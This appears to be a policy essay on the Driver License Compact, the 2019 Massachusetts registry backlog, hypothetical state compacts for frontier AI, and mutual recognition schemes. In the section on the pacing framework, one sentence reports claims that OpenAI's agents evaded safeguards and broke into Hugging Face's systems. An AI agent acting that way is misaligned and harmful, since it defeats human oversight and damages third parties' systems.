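Each state issues its own driver's licenses and lets visitors drive on licenses from their home states. Until the 1960s, a driver who lost a license in Ohio could easily get a new one in Oregon, because Oregon had no practical way to check. *Drunk Driving and the National Driver Register* (Segal 1985), a briefing for Congress, explains that a licensing office had to send an inquiry to every other state, which offices very rarely did because of the cost and effort.

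Some drivers also held licenses from several states at once. A truck driver could show a different license at each traffic stop, so that no state recorded enough convictions to suspend a license. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied 44 heavy-truck crashes involving drivers with bad records. Those drivers had 63 licenses, 98 suspensions and 456 traffic convictions between them, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) H-80-15* (1980). Eleven of them held 30 of the licenses. Investigators had to query nearly all of the 48 contiguous states to collect these records. Because the NTSB chose crashes involving problem drivers, the figures are weak evidence of how common the practice was.

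### Congress's advance consent

Congress consented in advance to interstate compacts promoting highway safety in *Public Law 85-684* (1958), including cooperation on uniform traffic laws, driver education and coordination of enforcement (Justia). States could therefore join a compact on drivers without seeking further approval from Congress under the Compact Clause. A Wyoming bill called the Driver License Compact "authorized by the Congress of the United States" (Wyoming Digital Collections). Congress's consent may also make the compact federal law, as it did for the prisoner-transfer agreement in *Cuyler v. Adams*.

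States responded much faster than they did to Congress's later invitation on power lines. Nevada joined in 1961, and 25 more of today's members joined by the end of 1969. The joining dates come from *Driver License Compact Non-Resident Violator Compact Member Joinder Dates* (2026), a list kept by the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing agencies. Only three of today's members joined in the 1970s. Eleven joined between October 1985 and November 1987, when Congress was passing laws on drunk and commercial drivers. Federal attention to road safety may have encouraged them, though the dates alone can't prove it.

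### From conviction to suspension

Members have enacted the compact in nearly the same words. The Michigan Legislature's *Driver's License Compact* (2018) contains the usual text, although Michigan has not joined. The compact distinguishes the state where a court convicts a driver from the driver's "home state", which issued the license and has the power to suspend it. The home state must treat four kinds of offense as if the driver had committed them at home:

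- manslaughter or negligent homicide with a vehicle
- driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs
- any felony that involves the use of a vehicle
- leaving the scene of an accident in which someone died or was hurt

Suppose an Oregon court convicts an Ohio resident of drunk driving. Oregon's licensing agency must tell Ohio who the driver is, which statute the driver violated, and whether the driver pleaded guilty. Oregon can bar the driver from driving on its roads, but only Ohio can suspend the license. If Ohio suspended licenses for one year for a first offense and Oregon for 90 days, the driver would lose the Ohio license for a year.

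The two states may word the offense differently. Oregon's statute might ban driving "under the influence" while Ohio's bans driving while "impaired". Under the compact, Ohio must apply its own offense if the two are of a "substantially similar nature". Without this clause, a driver could escape suspension by pointing to any difference in wording. Lawyers can still dispute whether two offenses are similar enough, and the compact creates no body to settle this.

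The driver can't avoid the suspension by moving to Indiana. Before issuing a license, Indiana must find out whether the applicant has held one in another member state, and it must refuse the application until the suspension ends. If Ohio revoked the license instead, Indiana law could let the driver apply after a year. Applicants with a valid license must surrender it, so that each driver has only one.

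For lesser offenses, such as speeding, the home state follows its own law. Ohio could add points to the driver's record for an Oregon speeding ticket or ignore it.

The compact sets no deadline for sending a report and no penalty for a state that fails to send or act on one. The heads of the licensing agencies can jointly set procedures for exchanging information. A state can leave by repealing its statute and giving the other members six months' notice.

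States have also altered the compact's text. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Interstate compact; motor vehicle convictions* omits leaving the scene of an accident from the list of serious offenses. It also gives the state's courts 14 days to report license suspensions to the registrar, a deadline not in the standard text. Under the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a suspension for refusing an alcohol or drug test can count against a license applicant even without a conviction.

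### Members and non-members

Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin are the only states outside the compact. Tennessee left in the 1960s and rejoined in 2020, and Massachusetts joined in May 2023.

A state can do much of what the compact requires without joining. In 2018, Michigan's legislature authorized the governor to join, but Michigan was still a non-member on AAMVA's April 2026 list. Even so, under *Mich. Comp. Laws § 257.318*, a driver convicted in another state can lose a Michigan license if the same offense in Michigan would have that result. AAMVA's *Michigan Joins State-to-State Verification Service Driver History Record* (2023) reports that Michigan became the 15th participant in an electronic exchange of driving records that October, ahead of most of the compact's members.

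Some members kept laws that undermined the compact. In 1980 the NTSB asked nine states to stop requiring nonresident truck drivers to get a local license if they worked for a resident of the state. The board called this requirement directly contrary to the principle of one license per driver. Seven of the nine states had already joined the compact, some more than 15 years earlier.

### The companion compact and the failed replacement

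The Nonresident Violator Compact covers drivers who ignore a traffic ticket from another state. If an Ohio driver ignores an Indiana ticket, Ohio can suspend the driver's license until the driver responds. AAMVA's *Driver License Compact* dates the start of the Nonresident Violator Compact's development to 1965 and its first signatures, by Delaware, Maryland and New Jersey, to 1972.

The Nonresident Violator Compact has 44 members. Georgia belongs to it but not to the Driver License Compact, while California and Oregon belong only to the Driver License Compact. Michigan and Wisconsin belong to neither, and Virginia left the Nonresident Violator Compact in 2019. Michigan's statute provides for suspending a driver's license over an unpaid out-of-state ticket only if the governor has joined a compact that requires it.

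The Driver License Agreement, proposed in 2002, was meant to replace both compacts with one text. According to Ballotpedia's *Driver License Agreement*, only Arkansas, Connecticut and Massachusetts ever signed it. Most states already belonged to both older compacts and would have gained little from a new agreement until many others had signed, which may explain why so few did. AAMVA's *Policy Position on Driver License Compact* (2026) urges states to bring their laws into line with the Driver License Compact instead.

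### The federal systems

Three federal laws created or encouraged systems that do part of the same work as the compact.

| System | Began | Basis | What states learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver License Compact** | 1961 | State statutes | Convictions of their own drivers in other member states |
| **National Driver Register** | 1961 | Federal law of 1960 | Whether another state has suspended, revoked or denied a person's license |
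| **Commercial Driver's License Information System** | After 1986 | Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986 | The complete record of each truck or bus driver with a commercial license |
| **State-to-State Verification Service** | 2015 | Supports compliance with the REAL ID Act of 2005 | Whether an applicant has a license in another participating state |

Congress created the National Driver Register before any state had joined the compact. For two decades the register worked by mail, and Segal notes that applicants often had their new licenses before its answer arrived. The Reagan administration proposed abolishing the register in 1981 but changed its mind, and a 1982 law provided for an electronic system.

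The same 1982 law offered states $125 million over three years to act against drunk driving. To qualify for a basic grant, a state had to suspend first offenders' licenses for at least 90 days and treat a blood alcohol level of 0.10 percent as legal drunkenness, among other conditions. Sixteen states had qualified by February 1985. The compact lets each state set its own legal limit and suspension length, so the grants encouraged uniformity that the compact does not require.

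The 1986 law on commercial drivers goes further than the compact. *Preliminary Review of State-to-State Communications and Actions Underway* (Breen and Tesler, 2019), a memorandum by two Massachusetts officials, explains that a state must notify the driver's home state within ten days of an offense that should end a commercial license. A shared database gives each driver one license and one record, an aim the compact pursues through promises between states.

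The REAL ID Act sets standards for the licenses that federal agencies accept, for instance at airports. States can use the State-to-State service to meet the act's rule that nobody may have more than one such license. Massachusetts began using the service in 2018 and soon had about 40,000 possible duplicates waiting for review. The District of Columbia joined 41 other jurisdictions in the service in September 2024, according to DC DMV's *DC Department of Motor Vehicles Joins State-to-State* (2024). AAMVA's *Committee Updates* describes a new version of the software, planned for 2029 and designed on the assumption that every state will take part. AAMVA linked the compact to the service in January 2024, so members now meet an obligation from the 1960s partly through a system that states adopted to comply with federal law.

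The compact still matters for ordinary drivers. State officials search the National Driver Register when someone applies for or renews a license, and Massachusetts licenses are renewed every five years. Between these searches, without the compact, a driver punished by another state could keep driving on a valid home license. The compact obliges the home state to act on a serious conviction when it receives the report.

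There is little evidence on whether the compact reduced crashes or repeat offenses. Its effect would be hard to measure because many states joined while drunk-driving penalties and the federal databases were also changing. The NTSB's 1980 study gives some reason for doubt. By then 29 of today's 48 members had joined, yet truck drivers could still spread their convictions among several licenses. But the study did not compare members with non-members, and the problem might have been worse without the compact.

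### The unprocessed notices in Massachusetts

On May 11, 2019, police in Connecticut arrested a Massachusetts truck driver on suspicion of driving under the influence of drugs. He refused a chemical test, and Connecticut suspended his right to drive there for 45 days, starting on June 10. On May 29 it sent an electronic notice to the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles through the commercial-license database. It also sent a paper copy.

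On June 21, the man's pickup truck and trailer crossed the center line of a road in Randolph, New Hampshire, and hit a group of motorcycles, killing seven riders. The NTSB's *Collision Between Pickup Truck with Trailer and Group of Motorcycles* concluded that several drugs had impaired him and that Massachusetts should already have revoked his license.

The registry's software could not handle a suspension that started on a future date, so it put the electronic notice in a queue for manual review. Breen and Tesler found that nobody seemed to be responsible for checking this queue, which contained 365 notices of serious offenses. Nearly all duplicated reports the registry had already dealt with. The truck driver's was the only one that called for an automatic suspension.

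An employee opened the notice the day it arrived but closed it after seven seconds. According to WBUR's *Audit* (2019), he told the audit firm Grant Thornton that he had no training in such cases. The Massachusetts Legislature's Joint Committee on Transportation found this credible and thought the auditors had focused too much on him (*Final Report of the Joint Committee on Transportation*, 2021). His main job was to resolve duplicate licenses, and managers had also assigned him to help the call center.

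The paper notice arrived amid a larger backlog. Staff had stopped processing mailed notices from other states in March 2018 and begun sorting them into bins by month. After the crash, investigators found more than 53 bins. CBS News put the number of stored convictions and suspensions at 45,000. Officials imposed 655 suspensions on 546 people within days and had suspended more than 2,400 drivers by mid-August.

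In its final report, Grant Thornton blamed a "long-standing policy" of giving out-of-state notices low priority, according to CommonWealth Beacon. In March 2019, the head of the unit responsible for the paper notices had drafted an email asking for five more full-time employees, but the auditors found no evidence that he sent it. The former registrar told legislators that she had put Massachusetts violations first because no other system would record them, whereas out-of-state violations also reached the federal register. The federal backup thus gave the registry a reason to neglect the notices, even though the registry rarely checked it.

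The registry was also slow with offenses committed in Massachusetts. A state audit in 2008 found that 7,500 to 9,000 drivers had kept their licenses for an average of two to four extra years, according to Claims Journal's *Mass. Drivers with Serious Driving Violations Allowed on Roads, Auditor Finds* (2008). The audit attributed this to delays at the registry and, in some cases, the courts.

### Whether membership would have helped

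Massachusetts did not belong to the Driver License Compact at the time of the crash. A car-safety advocate told New England Public Media (2019) that it was the only state that had neither joined nor arranged to share records regularly with the other non-members. The legislature's committee noted that registry officials had refused for 20 years to join compacts on out-of-state offenses. The former registrar understood that earlier administrations had cited a lack of resources.

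Joining the compact would probably not have prevented the crash. The compact requires members to report and act on convictions, but the Connecticut notice concerned a refused test after an arrest. Massachusetts broke the federal rules on commercial licenses, which gave it ten days to record the suspension. That deadline had passed almost two weeks before the crash. The compact sets no deadline, so a registry that missed the federal one might well have neglected the compact too.

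WBUR (2020) reports that the NTSB found similar failures in at least eight other jurisdictions, including Rhode Island and New Hampshire, which had belonged to the compact for more than 30 years. After the crash, Rhode Island prepared to send Massachusetts 22,500 notices dating back to 2017. It said it had already entered all of them in the national register, so the paper copies were duplicates.

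Membership might still have helped indirectly. If Massachusetts had joined in the 1990s, the registry would have needed staff to process out-of-state convictions, and they might have noticed the Connecticut suspension. Even a prompt revocation might not have kept the man off the road, because the NTSB found that his employer had failed to make sure its drivers were qualified. In June 2022, Massachusetts became the fourth state to join AAMVA's electronic exchange of driving records, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2022). It joined the compact 11 months later.

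## What an interstate compact on frontier AI could do

No state appears to have enacted or introduced an interstate compact on AI by early December 2026, and nobody seems to have published a draft, although a bill filed without publicity would be easy to miss. The word "compact" also appears in the debate with a looser meaning. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, is about how Congress and the states should divide the work, not about an agreement among states.

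State officials have instead formed informal groups that cannot bind states. Attorneys general from both parties started an AI task force with OpenAI, Microsoft and others. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* describes it as a standing forum for coordinating responses to new problems. Maryland's Democratic governor and Indiana's Republican governor began work on a joint AI framework in October 2026, according to Sloan's (2026) *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*.

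### A proposal for privacy compacts

The closest detailed precedent is a 2023 policy brief on data privacy from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio. Twelve states had passed broad privacy laws by then. The institute wanted states to form voluntary compacts whose members would enforce identical laws, and it expected more than one to form. Some states might join Ohio and Tennessee in a compact based on the privacy standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, while others might join one led by California.

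The institute saw an advantage in this rivalry, because Congress might leave lawsuits by individuals out of a federal law if many states joined a compact that did not allow them. It also argued that the compacts would not need Congress's consent, because they would neither increase state power nor undermine federal authority. It conceded that opponents might sue anyway.

The Buckeye Institute did not draft a text or propose a body to settle disputes. A dissatisfied state could leave and join another compact, so companies would have had little assurance that the laws would stay identical. As a fallback, the institute suggested that states closely copy a dominant law, and most later did roughly that.

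Rival compacts would work less well for frontier AI than for privacy. A retailer can follow one data policy in Ohio and another in California, but an AI developer would have to make the same model satisfy every compact.

### The call for a pacing framework

In September 2026, the legislators behind the three state frontier laws proposed a different kind of agreement, one among AI companies. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and independent third parties would be able to verify compliance. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott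 Wiener's office, linked the call to reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Unlike a compact, the framework would have companies as its parties. No legislature would vote on it, and it would create no obligations between states. A state that breaks a compact can be sued in the Supreme Court, but the five legislators proposed no penalty for a company that broke the framework. They also did not specify a pace or name a verifier. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and they did not want the framework to replace legislation.

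California may try to make pacing compulsory. A bill that Senator Josh Becker's office announced on December 4 (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*) would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies could spend on using AI to build better AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would be an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it without consulting anyone. If New York and Illinois wanted assurance that California would keep its limits, they would need something like a compact.

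### Three possible designs

The following designs are hypothetical, and each assumes that California, New York and Illinois are the founding members.

A *records compact* would commit members to sharing what their agencies learn. If a developer reported an incident to New York, New York would have to forward the report to California and Illinois within, say, 24 hours. Members would also exchange large developers' quarterly risk summaries. If a filing in one state counted in all three, a developer would file four summaries a year instead of twelve.

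Members would share enforcement records too, including investigations opened, cases closed and fines imposed. These may matter more than the incident reports, because they would let each state check that the others are enforcing the law. The shared log should also show how long each notice has gone unread, since many driving notices piled up that way in Massachusetts.

Under an *auditor compact*, an auditor approved by one member state could work in all of them, and every member would accept its reports. The compact would set minimum qualifications, ban financial ties between auditors and developers, and specify who could withdraw an approval. California and New York would also have to require audits, as Illinois does, because otherwise they would have no audit requirement for an Illinois report to meet.

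Several compacts for professions already work similarly. For example, the *Interstate Teacher Mobility Compact*, a bill in the Minnesota House of Representatives, is meant to make it easier for teachers to move between member states. A careless audit of a widely used model, however, would mislead every member at once, whereas a bad teacher harms pupils in one place. Auditors might also seek approval from the least demanding state. Each member should therefore be able to stop accepting an auditor's work while the others investigate.

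A *commission compact* would create a joint agency with its own engineers. The agency would set testing standards, such as how many attempts an evaluator must make before concluding that a model cannot break into a network. It would also review each developer's safety framework once for all member states, much as the insurance commission approves a policy for many states. State attorneys general would still bring enforcement cases.

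If the commission could reject a weak framework, it would give the three states a power that none of them has today, and so do more than harmonize their present laws.

| | Records compact | Auditor compact | Commission compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs Congress's consent?** | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Disputable, and safer with it |
| **Can legislatures delegate the power?** | They would delegate almost none | Yes, if the text sets the criteria | Yes for details, doubtful for overriding statutes |
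| **Who pays?** | Member agencies | Developers, through audit fees | Developers, members or both |
| **How fast can a standard change?** | Weeks, if agency heads control the form | Months by joint vote | At least three months under insurance-style rules |
| **How are secrets protected?** | A secrecy clause that covers every member | Auditors read documents on the developer's premises | Few copies, held by one body |
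| **What if a large state stays out?** | Members lose some records | The compact fails without Illinois | Developers face two sets of reviews |

### Consent and delegated power

A records compact or an auditor compact should easily pass the test the Supreme Court applied to the tax compact. A commission that sets binding standards would be more open to legal challenge than the tax commission, whose regulations were only advisory, although the insurance commission has set binding standards for almost twenty years.

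The federal government would probably challenge an AI commission. President Trump has called for a single federal standard, and the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group. Government lawyers could argue that a multistate body testing models for weapons or hacking abilities intrudes on national security, or that it burdens interstate commerce. Congress can authorize state rules that would otherwise fail on commerce grounds, so its consent would weaken both arguments.

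Congress usually consents by passing a law or joint resolution, which the president can veto. Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", as Sloan notes. Even with Democrats in control of both chambers, overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each. Consent to a commission therefore looks unlikely before 2029, unless it is part of a wider deal.

States could write the compact so that the commission starts work only after Congress acts. Every Vote Equal's *Background on Interstate Compacts*, a book chapter by advocates of a national popular vote for president, treats compacts that depend on accompanying federal legislation as a separate category. States could instead copy the tax compact and make the standards advisory in each state until that state adopts them. New York's new office could adopt them by regulation, but California's legislature would have to give an agency that power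 or vote on each standard.

State constitutions may also stop a commission from contradicting state statutes, as Colorado's did with the insurance commission. The EMS Compact's *Compact Resource Guide* explains that drafters write compacts with common constitutional requirements, such as the separation of powers, in mind. A frontier AI compact could set out the duties and the types of danger in its text and leave only test methods to the commission.

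Deciding who should set the computing threshold is harder. If the compact's text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, changing that number would take a vote in every member legislature. If the commission can change the number, it can decide which companies the law covers, which seems like more than a detail. As a compromise, the text could let the commission adjust the threshold within limits, for example between 10^25 and 10^27 operations.

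### Money, speed and secrets

New York offers one precedent for funding, since its Department of Financial Services can charge fees for its frontier AI work, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If a joint commission employed 30 people at an average cost of $350,000 each and spent another $4.5 million on computing and outside evaluators, its budget would be $15 million a year, or $3 million each if five developers shared it equally. Each share would be 0.6 percent of the lowest revenue at which the state laws treat a developer as large.

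If one developer stopped paying, the others' shares would rise to $3.75 million. The commission might hesitate to reject the framework of a company that supplied a fifth of its budget. A fixed fee, owed regardless of the commission's decisions, and some state funding would each reduce this risk. Federal agencies could also help without controlling the commission. The Council of State Governments lists funding, technical advice and participation in compact commissions among the ways they can be involved.

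Even a well-funded commission would have difficulty keeping standards current if it had to wait 90 days after each final vote, as the insurance commission does. The California pacing bill, by comparison, would have one state office adjust its limits every quarter. An AI commission could have the power to issue emergency standards that take effect immediately and expire after six months unless members confirm them.

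A compact could also keep its standards current by accepting the latest version of a NIST testing standard. The Buckeye Institute wanted companies that followed NIST's privacy standards to have a legal defense, because NIST updates its standards more easily than legislatures amend statutes. Some state courts, however, might object to a legislature adopting future versions of a standard before they are written.

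Sharing also creates more copies of sensitive documents. An incident report might contain a trade secret or details of how someone used a model to attack a power company. A compact is a statute in each member state, so it can exempt shared documents from every member's public records law in the same words. An informal agreement between agencies cannot change those laws.

Members should not send each other the most dangerous details. New York could tell the other members which company had an incident, when it happened, and how serious it was, and let their officials read the technical findings only at one secure site. Illinois developers can already place the same restriction on auditors. Classified findings would be harder to share because few state employees hold federal security clearances.

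### If a large state stays out

A records compact could work without California, because the same developers must also report incidents to New York. New York's office can already share those reports, so some sharing could begin without any compact.

A commission without California would save developers much less work, because they would have to send their frameworks to the commission and still comply with California's law separately. The insurance compact works without California, Florida and New York, but each of its approvals replaces dozens of state filings. An approval from an AI commission with only New York and Illinois as members would replace two filings.

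States without frontier laws have little reason to pay for a commission, since their residents would also get any repaired model. A compact can penalize a member that neglects its duties, but it cannot charge an outsider for the benefit. Members could reserve access to incident reports for states that contribute, although that would leave officials in other states less prepared for an emergency.

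### Does frontier AI suit a compact?

The argument for a compact depends on three features of frontier AI: it has few developers, a few states have most of the leverage, and technical staff are scarce.

Because few companies build frontier models, a commission with a small staff could get to know all of them. It would also save state agencies duplicate work. Without it, three agencies would each need people who can judge whether the same framework is sound. Companies would save little, since one with $500 million in revenue will barely notice two extra filings. The case for sharing the review of frameworks or audits is therefore stronger than the case for sharing paperwork. The small number of developers also makes it easier for them to dominate a commission, because they would know more than its staff and might supply its budget. Public meetings and conflict-of-interest rules would only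 partly solve that.

California, New York and Illinois have leverage because of their large markets and, in California's case, the companies based there. If these three states can set the terms for the country, they could keep copying each other's laws. Copying made their laws similar within a year, and no state had to give up the freedom to amend its own. A compact would add protection against the laws later diverging, which matters more to a developer planning years ahead than to a legislature that wants to respond to the next incident.

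Many state leaders also doubt that states should handle these risks. The governors want a federal framework for national risks and want states to protect consumers, workers and children, according to Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026). A bipartisan council made the recommendations, which the National Governors Association announced in *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). In September, 23 states asked Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). Supporters of a compact can reply that a preference for federal action doesn't settle what states should do until it comes. Governor Moore of Maryland told Sloan that without federal leadership, governors "cannot just sit on our hands". This reply works better for a records compact, which would help states respond to incidents, than for a commission that in effect sets national safety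 standards.

Few people can test frontier models well, and AI companies pay them more than state agencies can. A compact would let three states hire one team instead of bidding against each other. But the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs the same people, and a state commission could weaken it by hiring them away. The best reply is that companies take part in federal testing voluntarily, and states have no assurance of seeing the results. A commission could also contract with outside evaluators instead of building a laboratory. If the federal center gained legal powers and shared its findings with states, they would have little reason to create a separate commission.

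Even if all three features are present, a compact may come too late. Its members have to enact the same text, and CSIS found that frontier AI rules still differ in their definitions and scope. The power-line compact's text was finished seven years after Congress invited states to form one. A frontier AI compact could move faster if it had three founding members and took effect once two had joined. New York rewrote its law within months to match California's because its governor wanted the two to match.

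### What a later federal law would do

A compact without Congress's consent is state law, and Congress can displace it like any other state law. The members' promises to each other would not prevent this, because states cannot avoid a federal statute by making a contract.

The effect of federal preemption on a compact would depend on the law's wording. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026, that would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state rules on deploying, distributing or using them. An agreement to share records would probably survive, though states would have fewer records to share if the ban ended some reporting duties. A commission's standards for training would not survive. The commission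 might keep its power to review a developer's framework as a condition of offering the model to residents, but developers would argue that testing before release is part of development.

A compact should therefore include a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the text in force if a court strikes down one part. The states could then keep exchanging incident reports even if they lost the commission's standards.

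A compact with congressional consent would be in a stronger position, though not permanently. It would count as federal law, so its members could argue that a ban on state laws does not reach it, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress has repealed an earlier federal statute without saying so. A court might not agree in the case of AI, however. Congress could settle the matter with one explicit sentence, and it often reserves the right to change or withdraw its consent. It could also protect a compact by naming it in the June draft's exemption for state authority that the act itself grants.

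A compact could also make it easier for states to accept a federal rule. The equivalence clauses that Morrison Foerster describes set conditions that differ by state. If members wrote one set of conditions into the compact, their agencies could accept a federal rule through a single decision, and a developer would not have to file a federal report that counted in California but not in New York.

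## Mutual recognition of rules and of tests

A compact on frontier AI would require several legislatures to enact the same text. Mutual recognition avoids this, but the trust it requires depends on whether jurisdictions accept each other's rules or only each other's tests.

Suppose Ohio requires a toaster's cord to withstand a pull of 100 newtons, while Oregon requires only 60. If the two states recognize each other's rules, a toaster whose cord withstands only 60 newtons can be sold in Ohio, because it meets Oregon's rule. If they recognize only each other's tests, an Oregon laboratory has to test the cord at 100 newtons, and Ohio then accepts the laboratory's certificate.

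Either kind of recognition can also run in one direction. The table shows the main variants.

| Arrangement | Whose rules must the product meet? | Who checks it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual recognition of rules** | The exporter's | The exporter's authorities | Australia and New Zealand |
| **Mutual recognition of tests** | The importer's | Approved testers in the exporting country | The 1998 agreement between the EU and the US |
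| **One-way recognition of tests** | The importer's | Foreign testers that the importer chooses | Japan, for some electrical products |
| **Finding of equivalence** | The exporter's, once the importer judges them as good as its own | Usually the exporter's authorities | The clauses on federal rules in the state frontier AI laws |

One-way recognition is easy to set up because nobody has to negotiate a treaty. Hong Kong accepts every telecoms tester that members of the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC have accredited. Japan has been more selective. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that it had approved only seven foreign testers, on three continents, and that its reasons for choosing them were unclear.

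Mutual recognition of rules is more ambitious than a finding of equivalence, because foreign goods may enter unless the importing country can justify an exception. Few governments have adopted it. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 agreements to recognize tests but only two international systems for recognizing rules, one in the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand.

### Cassis de Dijon

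The EU's system grew out of a dispute over Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. Germany allowed the sale of fruit liqueurs only if they contained at least 25 percent alcohol. Cassis de Dijon, which French shops sold freely, contained 15 to 20 percent. When the German company Rewe-Zentral asked to import some, the federal spirits monopoly told it that the drink was too weak to sell in Germany.

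Rewe-Zentral argued that Germany's minimum alcohol content for fruit liqueurs worked like an import quota, which the European treaty banned. The European Court of Justice agreed in *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), finding no valid reason to keep out a drink lawfully produced and marketed in another member state.

The ruling allowed exceptions. Where the member states have no common rules, a country may enforce a rule that hinders trade if the rule is necessary for certain public purposes, in particular effective tax supervision, public health, fair commercial dealing and consumer protection.

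Germany relied on two of these purposes. It argued that weak drinks build up a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. The court replied that Germans could already buy many weak drinks and usually diluted the strong ones. Germany also argued that weak liqueurs had an unfair advantage, because high taxes made alcohol the most expensive ingredient. The court replied that a label stating the drink's origin and strength would protect buyers well enough. A country therefore has to show that its rule serves a public purpose and that a milder measure would not achieve it.

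The EU supplements this principle with common rules and enforcement. For products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, EU laws set common safety objectives, and voluntary European standards give manufacturers a recognized way to meet them. The European Commission can take a country that blocks lawful goods to court. These institutions put strong pressure on member countries, and Germany accepted French liqueur only because a court with authority over it ruled that it must.

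### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's governments agreed to recognize each other's rules in 1992 and extended the scheme to New Zealand in 1996. Different state rules had "balkanised" the Australian economy, according to the Productivity Commission's *Mutual Recognition Schemes* (2015), a draft report by the Australian government's independent advisory body. The governments thought their rules aimed at similar results, and that recognition would be much quicker than negotiating uniform laws.

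The trans-Tasman scheme between Australia and New Zealand covers goods and licensed occupations. *Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement on goods*, a guide from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), explains that a seller who meets the rules where a good was made or first imported does not have to meet the other country's rules on composition, labeling and testing. The seller also needs no advance approval. A seller who is prosecuted can use the scheme as a defense if the label shows where the good came from.

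The scheme has three kinds of limits:

- *Exclusions* keep whole areas of law outside the scheme, including customs, taxation and intellectual property.
- *Permanent exemptions* cover specific goods, such as firearms, medicines, road vehicles and hazardous chemicals. All the governments must agree to add one.
- *Temporary exemptions* let one government suspend recognition for up to 12 months to protect health, safety or the environment. An extension needs the support of two thirds of the governments, which means seven of the ten.

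If Tasmania decides that a heater from New Zealand is a fire risk, it can stop sales immediately, but it has a year to persuade at least six other governments. Ministers from the member governments can also adopt a common standard by a two-thirds majority, and every member government must then accept it.

The Productivity Commission has reviewed the schemes three times. Its *Review of mutual recognition* (2003) found signs that the schemes were helping to integrate the two economies, though it had little data. The 2009 review again relied mostly on examples and qualitative evidence. The final report of the third review, *Mutual recognition schemes* (2015), concluded that the schemes were generally working well but might slowly lose their value. Some regulators did not apply recognition when they should have, permanent exemptions had increased, and the group of officials in charge was "virtually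 defunct".

The commission wanted governments to end the exemptions for road vehicles and hazardous chemicals by the end of 2018. MBIE's guide still lists both. In August 2024 the two prime ministers promised to reinvigorate the scheme, according to MBIE's *Overview of the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement*.

No court or higher government forced New Zealand to join, so the scheme shows that recognition of rules can work by consent. But the conditions were unusual. Australia and New Zealand share a legal tradition, have similar incomes and had lowered trade barriers between them for decades. Inside Australia, the federal government also paid states that met targets in a wider program of economic reform. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that the United States and Canada had many of the same advantages when they negotiated their free trade agreement in the 1980s, but did not try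 mutual recognition.

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the US

Governments have often agreed to accept each other's tests even when they will not accept each other's rules. The EU and the United States signed the most ambitious early agreement of this kind on May 18, 1998. American companies had feared that Europe's single market would shut them out, and chief executives from both sides lobbied for a single test that everyone would accept. Some estimates put the savings at more than $1.5 billion.

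The agreement has a general framework and six annexes, each for one type of product. Correia de Brito and colleagues traced what happened to the annexes.

| Annex | Planned transition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Telecoms equipment** | 24 months | Working since December 2000 |
| **Electromagnetic compatibility** (whether devices interfere with each other) | 24 months | Working since December 2000 |
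| **Recreational boats** | 18 months | Worked from June 2000 to 2006 |
| **Electrical safety** | 24 months | Never worked |
| **Medical devices** | 3 years, then 2 more | Abandoned in practice in 2003 |
| **Inspections of drug factories** | 3 years | Stalled, then revived in 2017 |

The two annexes that lasted dealt with fairly low risks, and telecoms equipment increasingly followed international standards. By June 2001 the United States had approved 23 testers for telecoms equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. But the annexes also became less necessary. Around the time the agreement was signed, the EU began letting telecoms manufacturers declare their own products compliant, so American exporters no longer needed an outside certificate.

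The boat annex had few users even while it was in effect. The US Coast Guard already let manufacturers certify their own boats, so only American exporters stood to gain, and most of them kept using European testers they knew. The annex covered only safety, and it stopped operating when the EU added noise and emissions limits to its boat rules.

### Why regulators would not rely on each other

The electrical safety annex failed over who would inspect the laboratories. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves laboratories that test electrical products used in workplaces. Under the annex, OSHA was supposed to rely on European authorities to visit laboratories in Europe. It received applications from 15 countries, largely in languages other than English, and rejected some of them as incomplete. It then insisted on visiting the laboratories itself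 and began charging for the work in October 2000.

The European Commission thought this broke the agreement. It also thought the bargain was lopsided, because American manufacturers could declare their own compliance in Europe while European ones needed an approved laboratory to sell in America. A joint committee could have dealt with translations and missing forms, but its members hardly cooperated.

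Medical devices raised harder questions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked all devices, whereas the EU let makers certify their own low-risk devices. The two sides also classified risks somewhat differently, and the annex needed a 21-page table to list the American device types it covered. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) by the TACD, a network of American and European consumer groups, objected that the annex handed a public regulator's duties to private companies in another country.

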